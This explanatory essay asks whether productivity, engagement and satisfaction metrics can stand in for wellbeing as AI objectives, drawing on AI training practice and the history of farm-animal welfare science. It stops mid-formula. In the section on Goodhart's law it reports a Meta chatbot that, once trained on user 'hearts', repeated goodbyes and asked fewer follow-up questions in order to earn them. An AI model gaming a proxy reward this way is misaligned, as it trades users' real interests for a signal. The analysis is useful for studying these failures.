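# Can productivity, engagement and satisfaction metrics stand in for human wellbeing in AI objectives?

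## Wellbeing, and the metrics used in its place

When use and ratings of an AI chatbot both rise after an update, the company learns something about its product, but it may also want to know whether its users are better off. That depends on their wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go for them, which no company can observe directly across millions of people. Developers therefore use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. A proxy metric often also becomes an objective, the quantity that developers train, tune or select a system to increase.

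There is a reasonable case for inferring wellbeing from such figures, because people are free to stop using a chatbot and most will not keep returning to one that wastes their time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) relies on roughly this argument when it treats daily, weekly and monthly return as evidence that the product is useful. The same page rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and adds that a shorter visit often means ChatGPT did its job. By this reasoning, more return visits are a good sign but more minutes may not be, although both measure use. Treating either number as a benefit therefore requires separate evidence about what makes a visit good.

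### Three kinds of metric

An output metric measures what people, animals or machines produce, such as litres of milk, parcels per hour or tasks completed. An engagement metric measures use, such as clicks, minutes, messages or return visits, and requires no opinion from the user. A satisfaction signal is a user's judgment of a product or an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Satisfaction signals come closest to asking people how they are, but they record what users think of the product or answer rather than how the users themselves are doing.

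Developers often build these metrics into chatbots during training. They typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's scores at the time reflected whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves. A second model, called a reward model, does much of the scoring. It is trained on human ratings to predict what rating a response would get.

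A reward model can also steer a chatbot without retraining it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports an early experiment in which the chatbot drafted several replies and the user saw only the one with the highest reward score. The experimenters judged each reward model by average conversation length, then tested the better ones for user retention, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

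Social media feeds use ranking weights. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it or replying, and the feed orders posts by a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes Twitter as the first major platform to release its formula. May 2026 documentation for the feed of X (formerly Twitter) still describes the score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

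Companies also use metrics to decide whether to release a change. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a rule for releasing a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better, no metric is significantly worse, and every guardrail metric passes a test showing that it is not appreciably worse. A guardrail metric is one that the company doesn't try to maximise but that can block a change if it worsens. A measure of wellbeing could serve as a guardrail, but the user metrics that OpenAI named for its own A/B tests in 2025 were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

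Managers' dashboards mostly contain output metrics. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), which Sarah Friar wrote for finance chiefs, recommends counting customer issues resolved, code changes shipped and contracts reviewed, and dividing the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. Its questions include one about time given back to people. None of its measures tracks how employees are doing, although Friar hopes they will get more meaningful work.

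### One metric from button to release

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows one satisfaction signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, through most of these stages at Meta. The team chose it partly because it predicted retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of their first-day replies that was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live tests. The team proposed using this score, along with other checks, to stop the release of versions that would score worse.

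They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

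About 0.1% of replies received a heart to begin with, so the headline 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million replies. The more important limit is that the validation doesn't compare hearts or retention with how users' lives were going. Hearts predict retention, which the paper treats as a sign of long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

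### What the metrics would have to track

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with instrumental goods such as wealth, which have value only as a means to something else. Product use and units of output look instrumental. They may lead to a good life or accompany one, and the three standard accounts of wellbeing differ over what they would have to lead to for a person's life to go well.

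Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a satisfaction signal is a plausible proxy, since people tend to approve of what they enjoy. There is also some case for using time spent, because one way of defining pleasure is as an experience that a person wants to continue. But hedonism counts pleasure and pain over a whole life, and Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, counted both the intensity and the duration of each experience. A thumbs-up records neither, and it rates a single answer at the moment of reading, not how the user feels a week later.

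Many philosophers think that hedonism leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the usual argument, Robert Nozick's experience machine. This imaginary device would give a person any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable, and the encyclopedia warns against dismissing them because of one thought experiment. But if Nozick is right, even a perfect record of how pleasant people find a product would be an incomplete record of their wellbeing.

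According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. This account is the best support for engagement metrics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. Clicks and return visits are also choices, so preferences could be inferred from them in the same way.

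People can keep getting what they choose without their lives getting better. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the person goes without. Someone who takes it fulfils one more desire each day and gains nothing, yet a product like this would have perfect daily retention. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Both responses weaken the link between desire theory and engagement metrics, because considered wishes and cravings look the same in a click log, as do informed and uninformed choices. Users can also be wrong about whether they got what they wanted, so someone who wanted sound medical advice may well give a thumbs-up to a confident mistake.

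Objective list theories hold that several goods, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, benefit a person beyond any pleasure or fulfilled desire they bring. Output metrics look most plausible under these theories, because output is a rough sign of achievement and completed tasks may also help a person obtain other goods on the list. Yet a count of tasks covers one good at most, and a person can meet a quota while losing sleep, health or time with friends. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes flourishing as covering health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. A single total would hide the trade-offs among these, which the paper describes as varying between people and cultures.

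Defenders of ratings and usage data fairly object that lists of what is good for people let a company decide what is good for its users. Laukkonen and colleagues share this worry, and want users and communities to keep control over the aims a system pursues for them. But this objection is about who should decide, not whether the metric is accurate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can believe that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and still oppose any interference with their choices. Similarly, a company can respect a user's decision to keep chatting without counting it as a benefit.

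### Harm that a metric misses, and harm that it masks

A metric misses a harm that leaves it unchanged. It masks a harm when the harm raises the metric, or when an average over many people hides a loss to a few.

These metrics often miss harms that appear late. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing reply may be acceptable and earn a good rating, but over several weeks the replies delay an honest look at the situation. Single-session tests cannot detect this. The paper accepts that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and retrieval, where the user can usually judge the result right away.

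A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is a very clear example of masking. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe how the bug gave users in one experiment very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because people clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant by comparison. Bing's executives judged progress by query share and revenue, and by those measures the bug was a large improvement.

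The team found the fault in the metric by splitting it into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The team wanted the last term to fall, provided that people still completed their tasks, because a higher value can mean that users are struggling. It made sessions per user a key part of its release criterion, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. That is sensible for a search engine whose users can easily switch to a rival. But sessions per user is still an engagement metric, and it would wrongly rate Parfit's drug highly because people keep coming back for it.

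An average can hide harm to a few users. Suppose that after an update, 99 of 100 users score one point higher on some scale, and one user who was already struggling scores 20 points lower. The mean rises by 0.79 points. An analyst who looks only at the mean will approve the update, and will be more confident in doing so if the sample is larger.

If a metric doesn't reflect a harm, the company can keep the metric and add a measure that does. If the metric rises because of the harm, pushing it higher will make the harm worse, so the company has to stop treating the rise as good news. If an average hides a loss, the company needs separate figures for the people most at risk.

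### Observing a metric and aiming at it

A metric that is a fair guide while people only watch it can become a poor one once they try to raise it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people try to use them for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that test scores can be good evidence of learning under ordinary teaching, but lose that value when teachers begin to teach to the test.

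Meta's hearts are an example of this in an AI system. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This pattern was harmless and even informative until hearts became a target. The chatbot then began to say goodbye more often. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version with no weight on hearts, 2.0% at the middle setting and 2.8% at the highest, where the chatbot sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts had been some evidence of a good conversation, but after training the chatbot could get them without the conversation being good.

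A metric can become a target even if it is never used in training. A company that tests many versions and releases only those that raise the metric is also optimising for it, though more slowly. So is a manager who promotes whoever scores highest on it. The damage depends on how strong the selection is and how loosely the metric is tied to wellbeing, and formal models can make this relationship precise.

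Farm animals are a useful comparison because they have been bred for yield for decades, farmers record their output exactly, and researchers can assess their welfare separately. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people, unlike livestock, can say how they are, choose between products and leave, so their ratings and return visits give some evidence of wellbeing that milk yield does not. Still, the first long public argument about whether high output means a good life was about farmed hens.

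## Laying hens: the argument that productive animals are doing well

In March 1964 Ruth Harrison, a British campaigner with no scientific post, published *Animal Machines*, a book about the indoor systems that were spreading on British farms. Egg producers were moving hens into battery cages, which are small wire cages set in rows inside a shed. Harrison estimated that 80% of hens were already indoors. The *Observer* ran two articles by Harrison just before the book came out, and about 320 readers wrote in within a week of the second. According to Kirchhelle's history of Harrison's campaigns, *Bearing Witness* (2021), the Ministry of Agriculture first meant to resist an inquiry, but it announced one six weeks after *Animal Machines* was published.

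An editorial in the magazine *Farmers Weekly* answered Harrison by arguing that animals would not thrive if they were truly suffering. An internal ministry minute held that officials could judge an animal's health and comfort by the "simple test of how they thrive", meaning how efficiently its metabolism worked. On this view, the government could not justify any controls without proof of physical cruelty or of animals failing to thrive. Farmers and vets called thriving "thrift", and in a laying hen its obvious sign was eggs. W. C. Tame, the ministry's deputy secretary, warned colleagues not to expect the public to accept the theory that animals thrive only when they are happy.

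Harrison had already attacked the inference that productive animals are doing well. Intensive farmers, Harrison wrote, acknowledged cruelty only "where profitability ceases", and antibiotics could now keep animals on their feet in bad conditions. Some calves on intensive diets gained weight quickly while their muscles went flabby and their livers suffered. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* quotes Harrison's description of animals that went on growing and reproducing through "discomfort, boredom, and a veritable denial of health". The point about antibiotics is the strongest of these. If output normally falls because bad housing makes animals ill, a drug that prevents the illness removes that warning without improving the housing.

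### What the Brambell Committee accepted and rejected

The ministry gave the inquiry to a committee under Francis William Rogers Brambell, a professor of zoology at Bangor in Wales. Its members toured farms in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands, heard evidence from Harrison and from the industry, and published their report in December 1965. Witnesses disagreed about how far thrift could be trusted as a sign of welfare. Kirchhelle found in the minutes that the British Veterinary Association called it a moderately accurate index, while the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare objected to treating it as automatic proof. These positions are close, since an index can be right fairly often without proving that the animals in a particular shed are doing well.

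The committee defined welfare as covering both the physical and mental well-being of an animal, which already made it hard to rely on egg counts alone. Two years later, in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), Brambell said people often told him that growth rate, egg production and milk yield were the only reliable objective measures of welfare, and that continued productivity was decisive evidence that an animal was not suffering. He rejected this as "over-simplified and incomplete". He compared productive animals to active people who gain weight during forced inactivity and would hardly take it as a sign of contentment or fitness.

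Brambell still had no doubt that contented animals do better, and he listed productivity among the things an observer should consider, together with an animal's cries, expressions, reactions, behaviour and health. He objected to relying on one number alone. He was angrier about the demand for scientific proof of suffering before anyone changed a farming practice, and replied that parents act on their own judgement when a child suffers, without waiting for a measurement. This is the weaker part of the address, because parents usually agree that a crying child needs help, whereas farmers and campaigners looked at the same caged hen and came to opposite conclusions, which is why a measure seemed worth having.

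In an appendix to the report, W. H. Thorpe, a committee member who directed the study of animal behaviour at Cambridge, set out a method for judging welfare. Thorpe warned against supposing either that farm animals feel just as people do or that they feel nothing. A judge of welfare could instead use evidence from physiology, such as pain nerves and enlarged adrenal glands, and from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Thorpe saw no essential difference in how behaviour is organised between a modern breed such as the White Leghorn and the wild jungle fowl from which hens descend. A caged hen therefore still has urges that the cage prevents her from acting on. The committee listed scratching, perching, walking freely and dustbathing, in which a hen works loose material through her feathers, among the things she could not do. Thorpe proposed drawing the line at conditions that suppress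 nearly all the natural behaviour that breeding has left intact, a test a farmer could apply without knowing how many eggs the hen laid.

The same appendix contains good evidence that egg production partly reflects a hen's welfare. Heat, hunger, disease, crowding and competition with other birds can shorten a hen's runs of laying or start a moult. Thorpe also noted that cages remove the pecking order, which gives timid hens a better chance to lay. If a timid hen lays more after a move to a cage, the extra eggs may reflect a real gain, because other birds no longer bully her. But they don't measure what she has lost by being unable to perch or scratch.

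The committee wanted every animal to have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, but it did not call for an end to cages. A ministry official noted with some relief that the battery system needed only modification. The agriculture minister told Parliament that most of the recommendations would require legislation (Hansard, 1965). Thorpe acknowledged how little anyone knew, and wanted several years of special research before expecting fully scientific answers.

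### The case for counting eggs

Defenders of egg counts can point out that producing an egg takes a great deal of food and calcium, and that a bird that is starving, sick or under severe stress tends to lay less. Riber, Casey-Trott and Herskin (2018), in *The Influence of Keel Bone Damage on Welfare of Laying Hens*, accept that a serious decline in welfare can reduce reproduction and therefore productivity. Farms already record output, at almost no extra cost, and two people who count the same eggs will get the same number even if they disagree about cages.

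Other measures have problems too. Many researchers use cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, as a sign of poor welfare, but Barrell (2019), in *An Appraisal of Methods for Measuring Welfare of Grazing Ruminants*, describes how taking the sample can affect the result. Cortisol averaged 56.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood in red deer stags that handlers restrained for sampling, compared with 8.4 in undisturbed stags at pasture wearing backpacks that drew blood remotely. A careless cortisol test can therefore measure stress caused by the handling. Observing behaviour avoids blood sampling but takes hours of labour. Barrell concludes that good health, growth, yield and reproduction are sound indicators of welfare and easy to measure.

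Those who replied wanted evidence about what animals feel. *A scientific assessment of welfare* (Duncan, 1974), written for a meeting of livestock scientists on productivity and health, began with the Brambell Committee's definition of welfare, which required considering animals' feelings. Ian Duncan, of the Poultry Research Centre in Edinburgh, and his colleague David Wood-Gush had been studying what fowls do when something prevents them from feeding, such as attacking other birds and preening at odd moments. Such work gave researchers signs of frustration that they could observe directly, without waiting for egg production to fall.

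According to Barrell's summary of the 1980 book *Animal Suffering*, the Oxford zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins granted the appeal of judging welfare by physical health but pointed out that good health is no evidence about an animal's mental state, and that high productivity need not mean high welfare. Fox (1981), in *Productivity and Farm Animal Welfare*, observed that many animal scientists still regarded productivity as the most reliable measure, and linked this to how easily they could measure growth, milk yield, feed conversion and eggs. Fox considered the assumption flawed. Farms have reason to keep records that are easy to collect, but that ease has no bearing on whether the records track welfare.

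Much of the disagreement goes away if a fall in output is treated differently from steady output. A sudden drop in egg production is a useful warning sign because several serious problems can cause one. Steady laying rules out only problems that would reduce it, and boredom, frustration and some kinds of pain may not. Riber and colleagues similarly write that productivity measures cannot stand alone, especially where they show no effect. Barrell repeats Dawkins's caveats but still calls output a sound indicator, without explaining how it would reveal the mental states that concerned Dawkins.

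### Eggs per hen and eggs per cage

So far "productivity" has meant the output of one bird. A farmer who pays for sheds, cages and labour has more reason to care about the output of the whole building, and crowding can raise that while lowering the output of each bird. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that each egg sells for 10p, each hen costs £18 a year to buy and feed, and hens lay less as the cage fills up.

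| Hens in the cage | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Income | Cost of hens | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | £120 | £72 | £48 |
| 5 | 280 | 1,400 | £140 | £90 | £50 |
| 6 | 255 | 1,530 | £153 | £108 | £45 |

Each hen lays most when there are four in the cage. The farmer earns most with five, and the cage yields most eggs with six. If e(n) is the number of eggs per hen when n hens share the cage, adding one more hen raises the cage's total whenever

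e(n + 1) > n × [e(n) − e(n + 1)]

Adding a hen raises the cage's total only if she lays more eggs than the combined drop in the other hens' laying. The fifth hen lays 280 and the first four together lay 80 fewer, so the total rises by 200 although each of them lays less than before. If crowding causes the drop, each hen is worse off in the farmer's best year. A manager who looks only at eggs per cage, or at profit, would see an improvement.

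Eggs per hen is the only one of these figures that could be much evidence of welfare, and even that depends on which hens the farmer counts. Suppose a farm houses 100 hens, 10 die early in the year, and the other 90 lay 300 eggs each. The average is about 270 eggs per hen housed, but 300 per surviving hen, because the second figure leaves out the birds that fared worst.

Thorpe called the evidence on whether hens laid better in cages conflicting, and cited a Californian comparison of 5,400 birds from 55 stocks in which hens on the floor laid more than caged hens. Brambell described the priorities of intensive farming as saving space and labour. A clear advantage in laying therefore does not explain why cages spread, and their commercial success was poor evidence of how hens felt in them, even for someone who accepted that contented hens lay more.

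### Broken bones in hens that go on laying

The keel, the ridge of the breastbone where a bird's flight muscles attach, often breaks in laying hens. Riber and colleagues report studies that found fractures in 36% to 97% of hens, depending on their age and housing, and bent or twisted keels in 6% to 59% of hens at about 60 weeks old. The damage occurs in both cages and open barns, though it seems to be more common in barns. Counting eggs doesn't include checking for this damage. Examiners find it by taking X-rays, by dissecting dead birds or by feeling the bone through the skin, which is quick but can miss small or recent breaks.

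Most fractures probably happen when hens with already weak bones collide with perches and other fittings. Eggshells take a lot of calcium, and breeding for early and continuous laying has made hens' skeletons more fragile. A hen starts to lay at around 16 weeks, when several centimetres at the tip of her keel are still cartilage, and the keel does not finish hardening until about 40 weeks.

Researchers have tested whether the fractures hurt. In one experiment, hens with broken keels were slower than others to fly down from a perch to a food reward. They flew down sooner when given butorphanol, an opioid painkiller, but the drug made no such difference to hens with intact keels. In a second experiment, hens received the painkiller in a particular place, and only those with fractures later preferred that place. The responses to the drug make these results persuasive, because slowness alone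 could come from weak muscles or from a difference between the birds that existed before the fracture. The hens with fractures in the second experiment had had them for at least three weeks, so the pain seems to last.

The effect on eggs is much less clear. Two experiments found that hens with fractures laid fewer and lighter eggs. In a commercial barn, hens with fractures tended to lay fewer eggs, but the eggs were heavier. A study of 47 commercial flocks found no association between fractures and egg production. Another study followed individual birds and found no difference in laying rate between the 28 days before a fracture and a similar period after its diagnosis. A farm could have many birds in pain and see nothing unusual in its records.

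Riber and colleagues suggest that output in animals bred for high production may respond slowly to a change in welfare, or not at all. Averaging across a flock makes any effect harder to see. If a fracture reduced a hen's laying by 3% (an invented figure) and half the flock had one, the flock's output would fall by 1.5%. Fractures build up over months, so a fall of that size could easily look like an effect of age, feed or weather.

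The most productive hens may even be the ones at greatest risk. In the study that followed individual hens, more new fractures appeared during the period of peak laying, and hens that had begun to lay early were more likely to have a broken keel at the end. This doesn't prove that laying caused the fractures, but a farmer who took early, heavy laying as a sign of good welfare would have thought that hens with a higher risk of fracture were doing better.

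### Letting hens choose

Researchers can observe what a hen chooses, since her egg production is little guide to what she feels. In 1977 Dawkins let hens move between a battery cage and a larger pen, and found to her surprise that they spent equal time in each. Critics replied that the birds might have been choosing what they were used to. Time is also an uncertain guide to importance, since a hen may need a nest for only a short part of the day but want it badly when she is about to lay.

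Dawkins next made the hens pay. *Battery hens name their price*, published in 1983, took its method from the economics of consumer demand. The researcher offers an animal something, such as loose litter to scratch in, at a cost in work or time, and then raises the cost. Food provides the standard of comparison, because everyone agrees that a hen needs it. The result is a measure of elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount obtained ÷ percentage change in price

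Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the price of both food and litter doubles. If a hen cuts her food from 20 portions a day to 19, the elasticity is −0.05. If she cuts her visits to the litter from 20 to 5, it is −0.75. The closer the figure is to zero, the less willing she is to go without. A researcher can also reduce the hen's "income" by giving her less time to spend, and record which things she gives up first.

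The method can separate a mild liking from something closer to a need. Hens are strongly motivated to perch, and Riber and colleagues note that they show unrest and frustration when they cannot. This evidence partly met the demand for objective proof that had annoyed Brambell, because it produces numbers that a sceptical farmer can check. In 1973 Wood-Gush cautioned that farming always frustrates some behaviour, and that researchers must still find out which frustrations do harm.

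The objection about familiarity remains. Thorpe illustrated it in the 1965 appendix with African buffalo that were captured in Kenya, penned and then released into Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they tried to get back into their old paddocks. Thorpe thought the smell of lions explained much of this. His wider point was that people could test the buffalo's preference only because the animals had lived both in the wild and in captivity, as few farm animals have. A fair test therefore gives hens experience of each option before they choose.

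An animal's choices can also harm it later. Perches are the clearest case, because hens strongly want them, but perches and raised tiers contribute to keel damage. A hen cannot weigh roosting tonight against a fracture months from now. Removing the perches would frustrate the whole flock, so researchers have tried to make them safer. Soft perches reduced fractures. Ramps between tiers reduced falls and collisions, and hens with ramps had fewer fractures at 60 weeks, although the difference had disappeared by 66 weeks. The researchers needed to know both what hens wanted and what happened to their bones.

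A choice may also reflect an injury. In one free-range flock, 54% of hens with intact keels used the small doors to the outdoor area, compared with 35% of those with minor fractures and 11% of those with severe ones. A free-range farmer interviewed for *What Are the Positives?* (Vigors and Lawrence, 2019) said hens stay inside because they are too frightened to go far and because their food and water are there. Counting the birds that use the doors would not show whether those that stay inside are contented, frightened or injured.

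### How producers judge welfare now

Some producers still treat output as part of welfare. Yang, Dwyer and colleagues (2024), in *Animal welfare with Chinese characteristics*, interviewed 30 owners and managers of large Chinese poultry farms by telephone in 2021. Half produced eggs and half raised broilers (chickens kept for meat). When asked what animal welfare meant, the broiler producers generally prioritised health and productivity, while the egg producers generally emphasised natural behaviour. High egg production also came up in the interviews as part of the definition.

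The egg producers' answers may give too favourable a picture, because 11 of the 15 producers in the study ran at least one cage-free system, while nearly 90% of China's laying hens live in conventional cages. Several called cage-free eggs "welfare eggs", and companies had promised to buy these eggs. The producers' familiarity with natural behaviour therefore comes partly from the market they sell to. Yang and colleagues cite European research in which farmers who defined welfare by biological functioning and productivity generally favoured conventional housing.

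Vigors and Lawrence asked 28 livestock farmers in Scotland, only two of them specialist egg producers, what makes a good life for a farm animal. The farmers talked about play, company and the freedom to go in or out. Most saw their job as meeting the animals' needs and preventing harm, and expected good experiences to follow. They inferred welfare from what they provided rather than from what the animals produced, so the study doesn't support the idea that farmers everywhere judge welfare by yield. But this inference also has to be checked against the animals themselves, since many hens in a well-supplied barn can have broken keels.

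Producers' beliefs about welfare may matter less than either study's questions imply. The Chinese producers chose hen housing mainly on the basis of profitability, leadership and company policy. The egg producers who moved away from cages did so largely because customers wanted cage-free eggs.

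## Dairy cows and meat chickens: welfare under breeding for yield

Testing whether milk yield indicates a cow's welfare requires a measure of welfare that excludes yield. Welfare Quality, a research project that began in 2004 and involved 40 European institutions, set out to produce such measures for cattle, pigs and poultry. Its *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) is the manual trained assessors follow when they visit a dairy herd.

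### How assessors score a dairy herd

Assessors look mostly at the cows rather than the barn, because whether a barn suits or harms a herd depends on the animals and the people looking after them. Their observations fall under four principles and 12 criteria.

| Principle | Criteria | Examples of what assessors record |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | No prolonged hunger; no prolonged thirst | Very lean cows; number and cleanliness of drinkers |
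| Good housing | Comfort when resting; comfortable temperature; ease of movement | Time taken to lie down; collisions with the stall; tethering |
| Good health | No injuries; no disease; no pain from procedures | Lameness and skin damage; mastitis, diarrhoea and deaths; dehorning |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour; other normal behaviour; relationship with people; emotional state | Head butts; access to pasture; how close a person can get; how relaxed the cows seem |

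The assessors then combine these observations in three steps. They begin by giving each criterion a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means that welfare is neither good nor bad. For lameness they first calculate an index:

index = 100 − (2 × % moderately lame + 7 × % severely lame) ÷ 7

A herd with 20% of its cows moderately lame and 10% severely lame has an index of about 84. A curve converts this index into a score. The project's scientists fitted the curve to the scores experts gave to imaginary farms. The experts did not regard every additional lame cow as equally serious.

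Next, the assessors combine the criteria into a score for each principle, giving more weight to the worse criterion. De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model*, report that hunger counts for 73% of the feeding score when it is the worse of the two criteria, but only 12% when it is the better one. A herd that scores 30 for hunger and 80 for thirst (higher is better) therefore gets 43.5 for feeding, rather than the plain average of 55.

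Finally, assessors use the four principle scores to classify the herd. An "excellent" herd must score above 55 on every principle and above 80 on at least two. An "enhanced" herd must score above 20 on every principle and above 55 on two, and an "acceptable" one must score above 10 on every principle and above 20 on three. Assessors leave the remaining herds unclassified, meaning their welfare is unacceptably low.

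These weights and cut-offs are value judgements, as the project's scientists acknowledged. They wrote that no gold standard for overall welfare exists, and they consulted experts and interest groups instead of settling the ethical questions themselves. According to *Overall assessment of animal welfare*, members of the public in 55 focus groups across seven countries accepted the 12 criteria but disagreed that some matter more than others, whereas the experts ranked disease above injury. The result of a study that compares milk yield with an overall score therefore depends partly on how the experts weighted different problems.

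### Milk yield and welfare across herds

In *Does milk yield reflect the level of welfare in dairy herds?*, Coignard, Guatteo and colleagues (2014) compared the Welfare Quality scores of 125 commercial French herds with their cows' milk yields in the 30 days before and after the assessment visit. Cows gave more milk in herds with less aggression and a better emotional state, as defenders of output measures would predict, but also in herds with more disease and injury. Overall welfare was not associated with milk yield, and the researchers concluded that yield should not be used as an indicator of it.

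A smaller comparison reached the same conclusion. In *Effects of milk yield on animal welfare in dairy cattle*, a presentation to the European Federation of Animal Science, Gieseke, Lambertz and Gauly (2015) sorted 40 conventional farms in northern Germany into three groups by yield. All the farms kept their cows loose indoors without grazing. Average overall welfare scores were 34.1 in the low-yield group, 39.0 in the middle group and 39.8 in the high-yield group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.127). Of the 12 criteria, only hunger differed significantly, and the high-yielding herds did better on it.

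The German study had 13 or 14 farms in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. In a linear fit across all 40 farms, scores rose by 2.3 points for every extra 1,000 kg of milk a year, but yield accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Even if that trend is real, a buyer who chose farms by yield would learn very little about how the cows were doing. De Vries and colleagues studied a larger sample of 179 Dutch herds and found that milk production did not differ between welfare classes.

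The overall scores have a flaw that affects all three studies. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows*, point out that a farm where half the cows have mastitis, a painful udder infection, still scores 64.5 for absence of disease if the herd has no other disease. The original calculation counts how many diseases pass an alarm level, so one very common disease lowers the score only to a limited extent. Drinkers, by contrast, have a large effect. When de Vries and colleagues recalculated the classes of 16 unacceptable herds as if each had enough drinkers, 13 moved up at least one class.

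This weakens the finding that yield and overall welfare are unrelated, but it doesn't strengthen the case for using yield as a measure of welfare. In the French herds, higher yield went with worse health, so giving disease more weight would probably have made the overall relationship negative. The favourable half of the French result is also less certain, because assessors judge emotional state by rating the herd on words such as "relaxed" and "happy", and Lardy and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how reliable those ratings are.

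### Evidence that poor welfare costs milk

The best evidence for the producers' view comes from a study of 3,887 Finnish dairy herds, *Can on-farm animal welfare explain relative production differences between dairy herds?* (Frondelius, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2020). Because a full Welfare Quality visit takes five to eight hours, the researchers used the shorter assessments that vets carry out each year on farms in a national health programme. For each herd, they calculated the difference between the actual milk yield and the yield a statistical model predicted from the cows' breeding, age, stage of lactation and season. A negative figure meant that the herd produced less than similar cows would on an average Finnish farm.

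They combined 29 of the vets' ratings, such as those for lying comfort, space, thinness and skin damage, into a single measure of poor welfare and divided the herds into five groups. The 183 herds with the worst ratings gave about 0.5 kg less milk per cow per day than predicted, and the 582 next worst gave about 0.15 kg less. The other three groups gave between 0.5 and 0.65 kg more than predicted. The gap between the best and worst groups is about 1.1 kg, or 4% of a typical daily yield. Herds with high mortality also gave less milk than predicted.

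These results are strong evidence that yield is related to welfare, because the sample was large, the comparison allowed for breeding, and the ratings came from vets who had visited the farms. However, the three better groups did not differ reliably from one another, so low yield helped identify herds with serious welfare problems but did not distinguish mediocre herds from good ones. Feeding, together with the cows' production potential and some herd characteristics, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation the researchers could explain, compared with 30% for the welfare ratings. A farmer can raise yield by adding concentrated feed without making the cows any more comfortable.

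Some of the Finnish findings even link poorer welfare to higher yield. Herds that scored poorly on access to pasture gave slightly more milk than predicted, as did herds with more veterinary treatments for reproductive problems or for a mixed category that included lameness. Herds with more treatments for metabolic, udder or nervous disease gave less milk.

But treatment records are hard to interpret, because an attentive farmer calls the vet more often. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Based Variables Used as Indicators of Dairy Cow Welfare at Farm Level*, describe a Danish study in which a suspiciously small number of treatments helped to predict which farms had sick animals outside sick pens or animals that needed to be put down. The high-yielding Finnish herds may have had sicker cows, or their owners may have been quicker to get cows treated.

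### Why comparisons between farms can mislead about breeding

Frondelius and colleagues controlled for breeding because they wanted to know how much care affects output, so their result provides little evidence about what happens when breeders change the cows. A farmer can get more milk by looking after the same cows better or by buying cows that produce more, and these can have opposite effects on welfare.

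A simple model makes this clear. Let C be the extra milk that comes from better care and G the extra milk that comes from breeding:

yield = starting yield + C + G

welfare = starting welfare + aC − bG

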